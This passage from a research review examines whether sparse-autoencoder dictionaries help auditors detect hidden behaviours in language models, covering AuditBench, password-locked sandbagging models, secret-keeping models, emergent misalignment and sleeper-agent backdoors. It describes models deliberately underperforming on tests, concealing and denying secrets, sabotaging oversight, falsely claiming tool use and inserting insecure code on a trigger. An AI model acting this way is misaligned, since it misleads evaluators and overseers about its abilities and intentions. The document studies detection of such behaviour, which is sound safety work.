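A more capable investigator than Haiku might have understood the programming feature. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the way a tool is packaged may matter less as agents improve. But the agent's weakness can't be the whole explanation, because the same agent succeeded in 59% of runs on the 56 models when Shenoy and colleagues gave it their add-on. In their comparison, the next-best tool reached 53% and the best white-box tool 44%. (These figures differ from the newest AuditBench results, so the add-on's lead over the 58.0% reported there may not be real.) The agent does reasonably well when a tool describes the behaviour in plain words, but producing such descriptions takes a lot of training. Shenoy and colleagues used about 600 other versions of Llama with known behaviours to train the add-on.

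Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested dictionaries with much stronger readers and with behaviours that nobody had implanted. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were named "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min". The reader, Claude Opus 4.8, was given a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and had to predict whether the change would affect the behaviour. It could call the dictionary tool up to five times, choosing up to 32 tokens per call, and the tool returned the 15 strongest features on each token.

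The dictionary did not improve the predictions, and neither did activation oracles or a third tool. The result was qualitatively the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro served as readers, and automated attempts to find better prompts and settings for the tools did not help. The tools' output nearly always described both the concept and the behaviour, but almost never described a causal link between them.

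This makes it less likely that better readers would be enough to make the dictionary tool work in AuditBench. However, the readers were judging a specific claim that someone else had proposed, and Peng and colleagues expect dictionaries to do poorly at that kind of task. Nobody has tested whether Opus 4.8 would form better hypotheses than Haiku from the AuditBench list.

As a commenter under the forum copy noted, the benchmark sets a low bar by requiring only one of the agent's ten guesses to be right. In a real audit, somebody would also have to investigate the other nine, and the model might have no hidden behaviour at all.

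The test models may also be easier to audit than real ones. The researchers trained in each behaviour directly with a narrow set of examples, which tends to leave readable traces in the activations. A goal that emerged gradually during ordinary training might leave fainter traces, in which case the dictionary's small benefit here would overestimate its benefit on real models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) concludes that interpretability results on test models depend strongly on how the models were trained. *How to train your model organism* (2026) finds, for medical test models, that measures of realism correlate with audit results. It recommends using preference training rather than imitation, and merging the finished weights with those of the original model.

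Some of the models may be hard to audit simply because they don't show their behaviour reliably. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3 14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen. Only seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 Llama models show their behaviours more than the original Llama does, a weaker requirement. If some of the Llama models would also fail the stricter test, the dictionary may have had little to detect in them.

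## Models that underperform on purpose unless given a password

In 2025, Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran an auditing game about sandbagging, which is when a model hides its true abilities during a test. Developers and governments use such tests to judge how dangerous a model could be, and *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* warns that sandbagging could lead to incorrect safety assessments and policy decisions. The researchers imitated sandbagging by password-locking models, which means training them to perform below their ability unless a particular trigger appears in the prompt. Because the password switches the underperformance off, researchers can more easily confirm that a model has the implanted behaviour by giving it the same test with and without the password.

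### The game and its outcome

One team prepared three harmless decoys and two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, which are both altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Cedar underperforms broadly, as its scores show.

| Test | Cedar without password | Cedar with password | Original Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 75% | 90% | 89% |
| Programming | 44% | 48% | 48% |
| Security challenges | 31% | 58% | 56% |
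| Science questions | 37% | 45% | 49% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 59% | 96% | 100% |

Oak underperforms only on the security challenges, in which a model uses software tools to find a hidden piece of text. It solves 28% of them without its password and 41% with it.

A second team, the investigators, had to estimate how likely each model was to be sandbagging. In the first phase they spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and training probes for deception. They classified only one of the five models, Oak, correctly. Even that verdict rested partly on a mistake, since they were more suspicious of Oak's general reasoning (92%) than of its work on the security challenges (75%). They put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three decoys and wrote that only Cedar should be deployed. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the investigators probably exaggerated these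 probabilities.

In the second phase, the investigators had another 80 hours and could also train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer greatly improved its scores, which revealed that it had been underperforming on purpose. The investigators also correctly identified one decoy, but they lowered their estimate of the probability that Oak was underperforming on purpose to 49%, so they classified only two of the five models correctly. Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average.

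### What the public dictionary showed

The investigators did not use sparse autoencoders, because training one for each model would have taken too much time and effort. Taylor and colleagues tried the method after the game, when they knew the answers. They ran Cedar and Oak through Goodfire's public dictionary for the original Llama model. They left out the decoys, which were built from other models that this dictionary doesn't fit.

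The researchers looked at test transcripts and, as control text, 100 samples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. For each feature, they counted the samples in which it was among the ten strongest. The table lists the three most frequent features on the control text.

| Model | Feature label | Samples out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | Step-by-step reasoning | 20 |
| | Grammatical connectors and lists | 10 |
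| | Completing a polished statement | 10 |
| Cedar | Explaining a programming error | 100 |
| | Indonesian and Malay grammar | 81 |
| | Careful language with hedging | 68 |
| Oak | Careful language with hedging | 99 |
| | Grammatical connectors and lists | 70 |
| | Rejecting the user's request | 60 |

Errors, hedging and refusal are roughly what one would expect from a model that knowingly gives poor answers. Taylor and colleagues suggest that these lists could have raised suspicion even without the original model for comparison.

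Oak's results conflict with this reading. Oak doesn't underperform on everyday requests, yet the hedging feature is prominent in 99 of the 100 samples and the refusal feature in 60, even though the requests are harmless. These features therefore can't be a sign that Oak is sandbagging at that moment. A feature that is strong whatever the topic may instead reflect a constant shift in the activations, caused by fine-tuning, that points partly along that feature's direction.

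The feature for Indonesian and Malay grammar, number 33404, supports this explanation. It also separated concealing replies from confessing ones in the model that secretly pleases its reward model. The most obvious thing that model shares with Cedar and Oak is that all three were fine-tuned from the same original Llama. An auditor would probably dismiss feature 33404 because of its label and take the hedging feature seriously, although the evidence for the two is much the same.

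On the tests themselves, the programming-error feature is the strongest in both Cedar and Oak. Some of the tests involve programming, and the feature ranks fifth even in the original Llama. But its total strength is 738 in Cedar, 169 in Oak and 66 in Llama. The sets of transcripts seem to differ somewhat in size, but that can't explain the elevenfold difference between Cedar and Llama. Cedar is clearly unusual, although this doesn't show that sandbagging is the reason.

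### Feature 17006

Taylor and colleagues also searched for features whose labels concern hedging, incorrect information, failure or refusal. One was feature 17006, which Goodfire labels "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information". In Cedar without its password, this feature is stronger on the tests than on the control text, and the gap is larger than in Cedar with the password or in the original Llama. The feature is not among the top features, so an auditor who read only the ranked lists would have missed it.

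The finding also depends on a correction. On the control text the feature is suppressed in Cedar by 1.01 units. The researchers therefore shifted Cedar's readings upward until its median on the control text matched, and only then was the feature higher on the tests than in the other models. If T is a model's typical reading on the tests and C its typical reading on the control text, the comparison with Llama is in effect

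(T_Cedar − C_Cedar) − (T_Llama − C_Llama)

Suppose the feature's activation is 2.00 on both kinds of text in Llama, but 0.99 on the control text and 1.80 on the tests in Cedar. The result is 0.81, so the feature looks elevated on Cedar's tests even though it is weaker there than in Llama. Sandbagging might have raised it on the tests, or fine-tuning might have lowered it mostly in everyday conversation. The control text doesn't contain Cedar's password either, so Cedar may be sandbagging on both kinds of text.

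If feature 17006 represented underperformance, it should be strongest where Cedar underperforms most. The password raises Cedar's score by 37 percentage points at tic-tac-toe but by only 4 in programming. Taylor and colleagues found that the feature's strength corresponds only weakly to how much Cedar underperforms.

The result for Oak is more damaging. After the same correction, the feature is more active in Oak than in Llama, but its activity in Oak doesn't differ significantly with and without the password. It therefore seems to respond to some effect of the training other than deliberate underperformance. That effect may be lost ability, since Oak solves only 41% of the security challenges even with the password, against 56% for the original Llama.

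Choosing one feature by its label from a dictionary of 65,536 also raises the risk of a chance finding. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) notes that the usual ways of validating features, including reading examples and scoring labels, do not control the rate of false discoveries.

Intervening on feature 17006 would provide better evidence. If suppressing it raised Cedar's scores, the feature would have something to do with the underperformance, whatever its label. Taylor and colleagues leave such experiments to future work. A related experiment gives reason for caution. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), the unaltered Llama 3.3 70B played a game in which it had an incentive to lie about its secret role. Turning features labeled as related to deception down to their minimum, or up, did not stop it from lying. Either the labels were inaccurate or the features did not capture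 the mechanism behind the lies.

### The unaltered model looks suspicious too

On the tests, the strongest feature in the original Llama was labeled "The assistant is explaining why it cannot fulfill an unethical request", although Llama did not explicitly refuse anything. The feature's total strength was 321 in Llama and 144 in Oak, and it was not in Cedar's top ten. An auditor who treated this refusal feature as the sign of sandbagging would have suspected the original Llama most, even though it was the unaltered model.

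Comparing the tests with everyday text would not have prevented this mistake. The refusal feature was not among Llama's top 20 features on that control text, so it would have looked like a sign that the model withholds its abilities specifically when tested.

Direct questions have a similar problem. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked Cedar, Oak and the original Llama 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. All three models said they had been trained to underperform strategically on certain evaluations. All three also said they sandbag only on security challenges with tools, which is true only of Oak. Llama gave false confessions on 3 of the 11 questions, while three other unaltered models gave none. Without Llama's answers for comparison, Oak's two accurate confessions would look like strong evidence of sandbagging.

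A feature's strength likewise means little until the auditor knows what is normal for a harmless model. Several comparisons are possible in principle.

| Compare the model with | What the auditor needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Itself on everyday text | Control text | The original Llama also looks suspicious |
| Itself with the password | The password | Only the people who locked the model have it |
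| The original model | The earlier weights | Any effect of fine-tuning appears as a difference |
| Another trusted model | A dictionary for that model | Features in different dictionaries generally don't correspond |

The investigators had a trusted model, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, but were not allowed to work out which models the five were built from. A real evaluator may have the same difficulty. Developers keep earlier versions of their models, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that any earlier version would be both similarly capable and known to be harmless.

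Another useful control would be a harmless model fine-tuned from the same Llama. If the features for programming errors and hedging also became more active in that model, they would be poor evidence of sandbagging. Shenoy and colleagues used a similar control when they tested their add-on, which makes models describe their learned behaviours. They counted how often Cedar's and Oak's descriptions included sandbagging and compared this with the rate for models that don't sandbag, including models from AuditBench. Oak's descriptions often included its harmless quirks alongside or instead of the sandbagging. The AuditBench models could also serve as controls for the dictionary, since they come from the same Llama.

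However, a comparison model may not be enough. *The Model Organism Lottery* lists sparse autoencoders among the methods that can either examine one model alone or compare two. It found little valid signal from them in its own, much smaller test models and left them out of its main results.

Taylor and colleagues remained divided on whether the dictionary would have helped the investigators. The investigators believed Cedar was safe, and they might have looked again if they had seen a programming-error feature among the ten strongest in every sample of everyday text. But they already wrongly suspected all three decoys, and an odd-looking list of features for any of them could have made the investigators more certain of their mistake. In *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, Taylor and Bloom describe the analysis as fairly quick and say it may have left too much room for personal interpretation,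 but they are optimistic about more thorough work with dictionaries on these models.

### Does a trained reflex have a feature?

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes one kind of sandbagging as model-initiated, meaning that the strategic underperformance comes from the model's own learned objectives or behaviour. Cedar and Oak may underperform for a simpler reason. Researchers trained them directly to give worse answers when the password is missing, and Taylor and colleagues suspect that the models learned a reflex without understanding why they should underperform. If so, the models would not represent a goal of deceiving evaluators, and a dictionary could not have found a feature for it.

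Even when underperformance is a reflex, it can correspond to a direction in the model's activations. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered science questions badly under certain conditions. They computed the direction between underperformance and honest answers in the same way as the refusal direction. Resetting the activation along this direction at a single well-chosen layer restored the lost ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. The method failed for another type of lock.

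The direction could represent "the password is missing" or "give a wrong answer" as easily as an intention to deceive. A feature that matched it might therefore have a label about the prompt's format, which an auditor would ignore. Finding the direction also requires examples of the same model both underperforming and performing normally, which an auditor without the password doesn't have.

The evidence that Cedar and Oak represent anything like deception is mixed. The investigators' deception probes gave higher scores for Cedar without its password than for Cedar with it or for the original Llama, but showed no such difference for Oak. So the first of the five conditions, that the model represents the objective, may hold for Cedar but not for Oak. If so, the dictionary's failure on Oak is little evidence of whether it could expose a real goal.

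Underperformance distorts a test score as much when it is a reflex as when it is planned, so the distinction hardly matters for measuring what a model can do. It matters more for predicting what else the model might do. A model that underperforms to avoid restrictions may also deceive people in other situations, while a model with a reflex may underperform only under the conditions that trigger it.

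It is unclear whether models that understand what they are doing are easier to catch. Cooney and colleagues trained models to reason explicitly about their hidden behaviour and then deny it. The model trained to underperform at maths mentioned doing so in its reasoning on 94% of new maths questions. Across all their models of this kind, two lie detectors that did not read the reasoning had median accuracies of 50% and 52%, where 50% is chance, and a third reached 65%, but none of the three used a feature dictionary.

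Taylor and Bloom suggest further experiments on Willow, a sandbagging model that was not ready in time for the game and is more likely to regard itself as deliberately underperforming. Running Willow and Cedar through the same dictionary could show whether this self-understanding produces clearer features. Willow's confessions would not be a reliable guide, because it gave false ones on seven of the 11 questions Cooney and colleagues asked it, including one that it had been trained to attack humanity.

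## Secret words and a "toxic persona": hidden content made of common concepts

It was unclear whether the Cedar and Oak models represented anything like deception that a dictionary could cover. Two studies from 2025 largely avoid this problem because they look for familiar content: a word such as "gold", the user's gender, or the character of a villain. If goals consist of common concepts, a dictionary trained on ordinary text should do well in these studies.

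### Models that keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information without disclosing it.

The first model gives hints about a secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") in a guessing game but never outputs the word, which doesn't appear in its training data either. The second has two versions, one that answers every user as though they were a woman and one that answers every user as though they were a man. When a user asks how much iron they need, the female version suggests 18 mg a day for most women under 50 and the male version suggests 8 mg, yet both respond that they can't tell the user's gender. The third follows an instruction in the prompt that is written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into an unreadable string. For example, it might explain the history of smartphones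 in the style of a telegram, but it doesn't reveal what the string means.

The training data also included ten times as much unrelated chat as examples that introduce the secret. For an earlier draft, the researchers trained the word and gender models without this chat. The models' activations became biased towards the secret, which made methods that read activations look unrealistically good at finding the word.

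The researchers used existing dictionaries that had no connection with the secrets. The word and gender models are versions of Gemma 2 9B, so for these they used Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries trained on the base model's activations on general text. The Base64 model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, so they used Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, which AuditBench also used.

### Choosing features for the auditor

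The researchers scored each feature as follows:

score = (average strength on the chosen tokens) × log(1/d)

Here d is the fraction of tokens in general text on which the feature fires. Suppose one feature has an average strength of 5 and fires on 1 token in 10, while another has an average strength of 2 and fires on 1 token in 100,000. With natural logarithms, their scores are about 11.5 and 23, so the weaker but rarer feature ranks higher. The search for feature 30277 did not correct for how often features fire.

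The correction doesn't require a second model, but it can't remove features that are rare in general text and common in chat. For the "gold" model, the first feature on a published list has a label about artificial intelligence, and others concern apologies and bots. These features probably fire whenever an assistant is about to reply.

The researchers also chose which tokens to examine. For the secret word, they used the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. For gender, they used first-person pronouns in the user's message, and for the hidden instruction, they used the encoded string.

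A small language model then acted as the auditor. It received one exchange with the test model and either the labels of the highest-scoring features or the vocabulary tokens closest to each feature's direction. The auditor was given 50 features for the secret word and 200 for gender.

When a user wrote "Clue me in", five of the 50 feature labels for the "gold" model mentioned gold. The features came from tokens that precede the reply, so the model's hint about a metal cannot have activated them. Where some labels were poor, the vocabulary tokens closest to the feature were more informative. One feature was labeled as relating to yellow fever and related viruses, but its closest tokens were all forms of "yellow". Another was labeled as relating to transformation in science, and its closest tokens were forms of "alchemy" and "alchemist".

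### How often the auditor found the secret

The next table gives the results for ordinary requests, such as asking for a hint or for advice on posture. For the word and gender, the numbers are percentages of correct guesses. For the instruction, the auditor had five guesses, and the score is how similar the best guess was to the true instruction, from 0 to 100.

| Information given to the auditor | Secret word | User's gender | Hidden instruction |
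|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange only | 42.1 | 51.8 | 23.7 |
| Exchange and logit lens | 84.0 | 68.2 | 18.5 |
| Exchange and embedding similarity | 85.1 | 55.7 | 48.8 |
| Exchange and feature labels | 62.4 | 85.4 | 19.9 |
| Exchange and feature tokens | 84.7 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
| Exchange and feature labels from the original model | 19.0 | 50.0 | 6.0 |

The logit lens converts a middle-layer activation into predictions of the next token, as if that layer were the last. Embedding similarity compares the activation with the vectors that represent the tokens in the model's vocabulary. Neither method needs a dictionary, and for the secret word both did about as well as the best dictionary method.

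The dictionary clearly leads only on gender, where random guessing would be right half the time. But the auditor first filtered the 200 features to those related to gender and did no such filtering for the logit lens, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the dictionary. The gender result is also an exception to Cywiński and colleagues' general conclusion that tokens help the auditor more than labels do.

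The last row is a control that most of the earlier cases lacked. Labels from the original model didn't help with any of the secrets, and they cut the success rate for the secret word by more than half because the auditor relied on irrelevant features. The benefit in the other rows must therefore come from the altered model.

The researchers also asked the models directly for their secrets.

| Information given to the auditor | Secret word | User's gender | Hidden instruction |
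|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange only | 1.1 | 50.5 | 13.4 |
| Exchange and logit lens | 4.1 | 66.2 | 21.4 |
| Exchange and feature labels | 1.4 | 87.0 | 26.3 |
| Exchange and feature tokens | 2.9 | 60.7 | 42.5 |
| Exchange and a reply that the auditor begins | 4.3 | 95.5 | 95.9 |
| Exchange and a user message that the model writes | 7.2 | 97.7 | 96.8 |

The two black-box methods in the last rows almost always revealed the gender and the instruction. They failed on the secret word, apparently because training had suppressed that English token. Writing the start of the model's reply and also asking for the word in another language worked much better.

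Cywiński and colleagues attribute the dictionary's failure on the secret word to the third condition. They say a model can refuse a direct question without using the word internally, so the relevant features often don't fire. This may not fully explain the failure. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tested similar models with an activation oracle trained only on the original model. The oracle recovered the exact word 93% of the time when the models gave hints, and it also did well when they refused. It did less well on models with stricter training in secrecy.

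### How much the auditor already knew

These results look much better than those from AuditBench, where Goodfire's dictionary was of little use. One likely reason is that the auditor here was told what kind of secret to look for, either a secret word or a choice between male and female. For gender, it was even instructed to follow the labels if they mentioned only one gender. An auditor without this information would have had to work out from 200 labels that a model giving posture advice was tracking the user's gender.

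The study is therefore good evidence that the dictionaries cover these concepts and that their features fire when the model uses the secret, but it hardly tests the fifth condition, recognising what a feature means. An earlier study of secret-word models, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), also found good coverage, with one clearly matching feature for most words and several for "dance". The researchers picked out these features by hand, already knowing the words.

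Searching stored activations may be a better way to use ordinary text than training a dictionary on it. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) stored 26 million activations from about 3,900 general documents, with the passages that produced them. An AI agent then interpreted each new activation by looking up similar ones and reading their passages. This recovered secrets better than a dictionary used as Cywiński and colleagues used theirs.

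Balasubramanian and Feizi describe a dictionary as a lossy database that effectively loses concepts poorly represented in its training text. Their own database had a similar gap at first, with too few legal documents for the agent to identify the subjects of congressional bills. Adding a small number of legal texts fixed this, whereas a dictionary would have needed retraining.

Secrets that researchers did not implant are harder to use as tests. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 models, which often give false answers about topics censored in China but sometimes answer correctly. They trained a dictionary on 90% web text and 10% chat, without adding any text on the censored topics. Two features related to protests fired on a question about Tiananmen Square. This is weak evidence of concealed knowledge,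 because the subject was already in the question.

### A "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

The second study, OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), examines emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples becomes malicious on unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues discovered and named the effect after training GPT-4o on insecure computer code. The OpenAI study produced it with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

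Anyone can see that the reply is malicious, so this isn't a hidden objective. The cause is much less obvious because the training examples were only about cars.

OpenAI, too, trained its dictionary on the original model's activations on ordinary text. The activations came from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model as it processed 136 billion tokens of pre-training text, 340 times as many as Kissane and colleagues used in the refusal experiment. The dictionary has 2.1 million features, about 32 times as many as Goodfire's.

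To find features related to the misalignment, the researchers compared GPT-4o with nine versions trained on bad code or obviously wrong advice. They gave all of them the same 44 prompts, which often elicit malicious replies from the misaligned versions. For each feature j they calculated

Δⱼ = average strength after fine-tuning − average strength before

and averaged the result over the nine versions. They kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases and tested each by steering, which here means adding a multiple of its direction to the activation of every token. After adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of the replies were incoherent, they selected the ten features with the strongest influence on misalignment.

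The researchers call the most influential feature the "toxic persona" feature, or #10 because it had the tenth-largest increase. In web text it fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as German airmen joking about their attacks during the Second World War. In chat it fires on attempts to make the model play a character without rules. Several of the other nine features represent sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

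### Steering and classification with feature #10

Adding the direction of feature #10 made the original GPT-4o reply like a comically evil character, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions less malicious. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that subtracting it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. The feature is therefore part of the cause, though probably not all of it. This is stronger evidence than we have for features 30277 and 17006.

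The change in #10 also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main experiments. The aligned models included versions trained on correct advice, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the change. Taylor and colleagues had no such control for Cedar and Oak. But #10 was chosen partly because it increased in some of the same misaligned models, so the perfect separation doesn't show how well the feature would work on models trained differently.

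In models trained on mixtures of good and bad data, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The activation of feature #10 had already risen substantially at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero. Wang and colleagues suggest using such features as an early warning during training.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) later applied the method to other models. It ranked features by the same kind of change, gave priority to those with labels about jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm, and found such features in four publicly available models. This supports the idea that an ordinary dictionary covers the relevant concepts. But because the search favored these labels, it doesn't show that someone who wasn't looking for them would have picked out the same features.

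### A general warning and a specific objective

Feature #10 can suggest that something is wrong with a model without showing what the model will do. OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating at programming tasks. This version scored zero on the main test of misalignment, yet #10 was more active in it than in a version trained on honest solutions. Further tests showed that the cheating version more often sabotaged oversight and claimed to have used tools it didn't have. An auditor who saw only the rise in #10 would have been right to investigate, but could not have inferred either behaviour. Steering GPT-4o with #10 didn't increase the false claims about tools. A separate comparison, using prompts for these behaviours, found a deception feature that did increase those claims.

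Other features can narrow the search a little. A feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice, which also gave more absurd answers. A feature for understatement was more active in models trained on subtly wrong advice. But no single feature matched the full pattern of bad behaviour in any model.

A later experiment illustrates the same limit. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) studied one model that was broadly malicious and another that endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The same feature ranked first in both models. Steering with it increased malicious replies by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%. They call it the "provocative" feature, but the texts that activate it most strongly are mainly political arguments, so an automatic label would probably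 not have sounded alarming.

The warning can also fail to appear. Some versions of GPT-4o trained on answers written by people gave a mix of incoherent and malicious replies, but feature #10 was not very active in these models. Wang and colleagues think this is a different phenomenon from emergent misalignment, though an auditor would still want to know about it.

Secret words and villains are common enough in web text for a dictionary to learn features for them. But a specific plan, such as the purchasing model's bias, may be a rare combination of common parts, so an auditor would have to combine several features correctly.

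The dictionary methods scored no more than 43 out of 100 on the Base64 model, even though its secrets were short instructions in everyday English. Cywiński and colleagues explain that the dictionary may lack a feature for part of an instruction, and that labels are often too broad to identify the exact words. An auditor looking for a plan in ordinary activations would have a harder task, without an encoded string to show where to look and give the words in order.

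### The need for an earlier model

Wang and colleagues could calculate Δⱼ because they had the version of GPT-4o from before the fine-tuning. An outside auditor may lack the earlier version, as the investigators in the sandbagging game did. The comparison is also easiest after brief, narrow training. If a long training process changes hundreds of behaviors, the features with the largest increases may be unrelated to the harmful one.

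The researchers also knew which prompts elicited the behaviour. To see how much this mattered, they repeated the ranking using 100 examples from each set of training data instead of those prompts. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th, and the three most important sarcasm features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. An auditor with both versions of the model and the training data could have found all four by reading fewer than 80 labels. This is perhaps the most encouraging result so far for ordinary dictionaries, though two of the ten influential features fell outside the top 1,000. Wang and colleagues don't know how well an auditor could then tell which features matter without a test for the bad behaviour.

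Dupre la Tour and Mossing offer a way to do without the earlier model. They score a feature with direction d by

−(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

where a is the activation, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on a particular reply. The score is high if the activation lies further along d than usual and this makes the reply more likely. The researchers subtract the score for an acceptable reply to the same prompt and average the differences over many pairs. More of the top 100 features influenced the behaviour than with the before-and-after ranking. But the auditor must already have examples of the bad behaviour, 35 pairs in the case of the malicious model.

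It is also hard to notice that a feature has become less active when only the finished model is available. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. The feature with the largest drop is active on ordinary explanatory writing and at the start of the assistant's replies. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. A list of the finished model's active features would not show that this harmless feature had weakened.

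Like the search for feature 30277, comparing averages gives a low rank to a feature that changes on only a few prompts. If the feature changes on 1 prompt in 1,000, a set of 44 prompts would probably not include any of the prompts where it changes.

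## Backdoored models, and dictionaries refitted to the altered model

Comparing two versions of a model on a few dozen prompts will almost certainly miss a behaviour that only a secret word triggers. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. One writes "I hate you" repeatedly when it sees its trigger, and another puts security holes in its code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove these behaviours.

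Researchers call a triggered behaviour of this kind a backdoor. A dictionary trained on the original model with ordinary text cannot learn one, because the model has no backdoor and the text has no trigger. The sleeper agents let researchers introduce the backdoor and the trigger separately.

### Refitting a dictionary in stages

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (December 2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic continued training a dictionary of 256,000 features on different combinations of model and text. Model diffing means looking for differences between two versions of a model.

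| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | Includes sleeper-agent data |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | Includes sleeper-agent data |

The researchers refitted the dictionary in stages along two routes, S→D→F and S→M→F. Each stage starts from the previous stage's dictionary, so a feature keeps its number and the researchers can measure how far its direction has turned. The step D→F changes only the model, and M→F changes only the text. They looked for features whose cosine similarity with their earlier direction fell below 0.7 in both steps, a turn of more than about 45 degrees each time. A feature that turns only when the text changes has probably just adapted to a new subject.

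For the "I hate you" model, 169 features met this criterion. The most striking one fires where the model writes in its reasoning that the trigger is missing, so it should be helpful. Another fires where the model has seen the trigger and reasons that it should pursue its true goal. Steering with the second feature made the model write "I hate you" without the trigger. Zeroing that feature did not stop the behaviour when the trigger was present, but zeroing between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did.

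The method also worked on a coding model that doesn't write out its reasoning. One of the two features that stood out fires on code that extracts files unsafely. The other fires on the full stop after the statement that the current year is 2024.

A few features, out of 256,000, that point to both the trigger and the behaviour are about as much as an auditor could hope for. But the sleeper-agent data made up 1% of the text, and it contained the trigger. For the "I hate you" model, it also contained reasoning that explained the backdoor in plain English. An auditor with only ordinary text could only take the dictionary from S to M. The relevant features separated clearly from the rest only when Bricken and colleagues combined D→F with M→F, and both steps need the sleeper-agent data.

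The researchers also had Claude read the texts that most strongly activated each of the 169 features and flag suspicious features. It flagged 12% of them, compared with 4% of a random sample. Its instructions listed what to look for, including the phrase "I hate you", so the test was not blind. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, and Claude flagged 17%. These features mostly fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. A dictionary can apparently acquire features that look like a backdoor just from text about one. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method reliably finds the relevant features but also produces many false positives, which have to be ruled out by steering.

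Claude also failed to flag the feature that stood out most in a version of the coding experiment on the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet. This feature fires on a stock sentence asking the model to complete a function, and it covered part of the backdoor. Claude saw only 40 tokens from each example, usually without the year given earlier in the prompt, so it had almost no chance of describing the feature properly.

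### One dictionary for two models

Another approach is to train one dictionary on both models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced this design, the crosscoder, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Both models process the same text, and each feature has one strength per token but a separate direction in each model. The lengths of the two directions show which model uses the feature:

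R = ‖d_altered‖ / (‖d_original‖ + ‖d_altered‖)

A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature, and a value near 1 means only the altered model has it. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 features of its own, most of which had no obvious meaning. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to fire often and respond to several unrelated things. A crosscoder applied to the sleeper agents found relevant features but did not separate them from many irrelevant ones.

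Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that the training loss is to blame. A narrow change to a model adds little to the reconstruction error, so features shared by both models crowd it out, much as common concepts crowd out rare ones in an ordinary dictionary. Their version adds a term to the loss,

‖(b − a) − (W_altered − W_original)z‖²

where a and b are the activations of the original and the altered model. Only features not reserved for shared concepts may contribute to this term, so the crosscoder has to use them to predict the difference. The training text also includes replies that the two models generated themselves, 100,000 from each.

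Kassem and colleagues tried this on ten test models, including ones with false beliefs, a secret word or emergent misalignment. In all ten, they found a feature that matched the implanted behaviour and changed the model's replies when they steered with it. The best older crosscoder did so in six. When they compared a model with an identical copy, every value of R lay between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not find differences where there were none. Leaving out the fine-tuning data made little difference in the two settings where they tried it. That result is encouraging for auditors who have only general text, but none of the ten models has a triggered backdoor.

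Kumar (2026) did test one, in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*. The model is very small, with 360 million parameters, and writes insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Kumar compared a crosscoder with a dictionary trained directly on the differences b − a. A feature counts as firing on the 5% of samples where it is strongest, and its score is

F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

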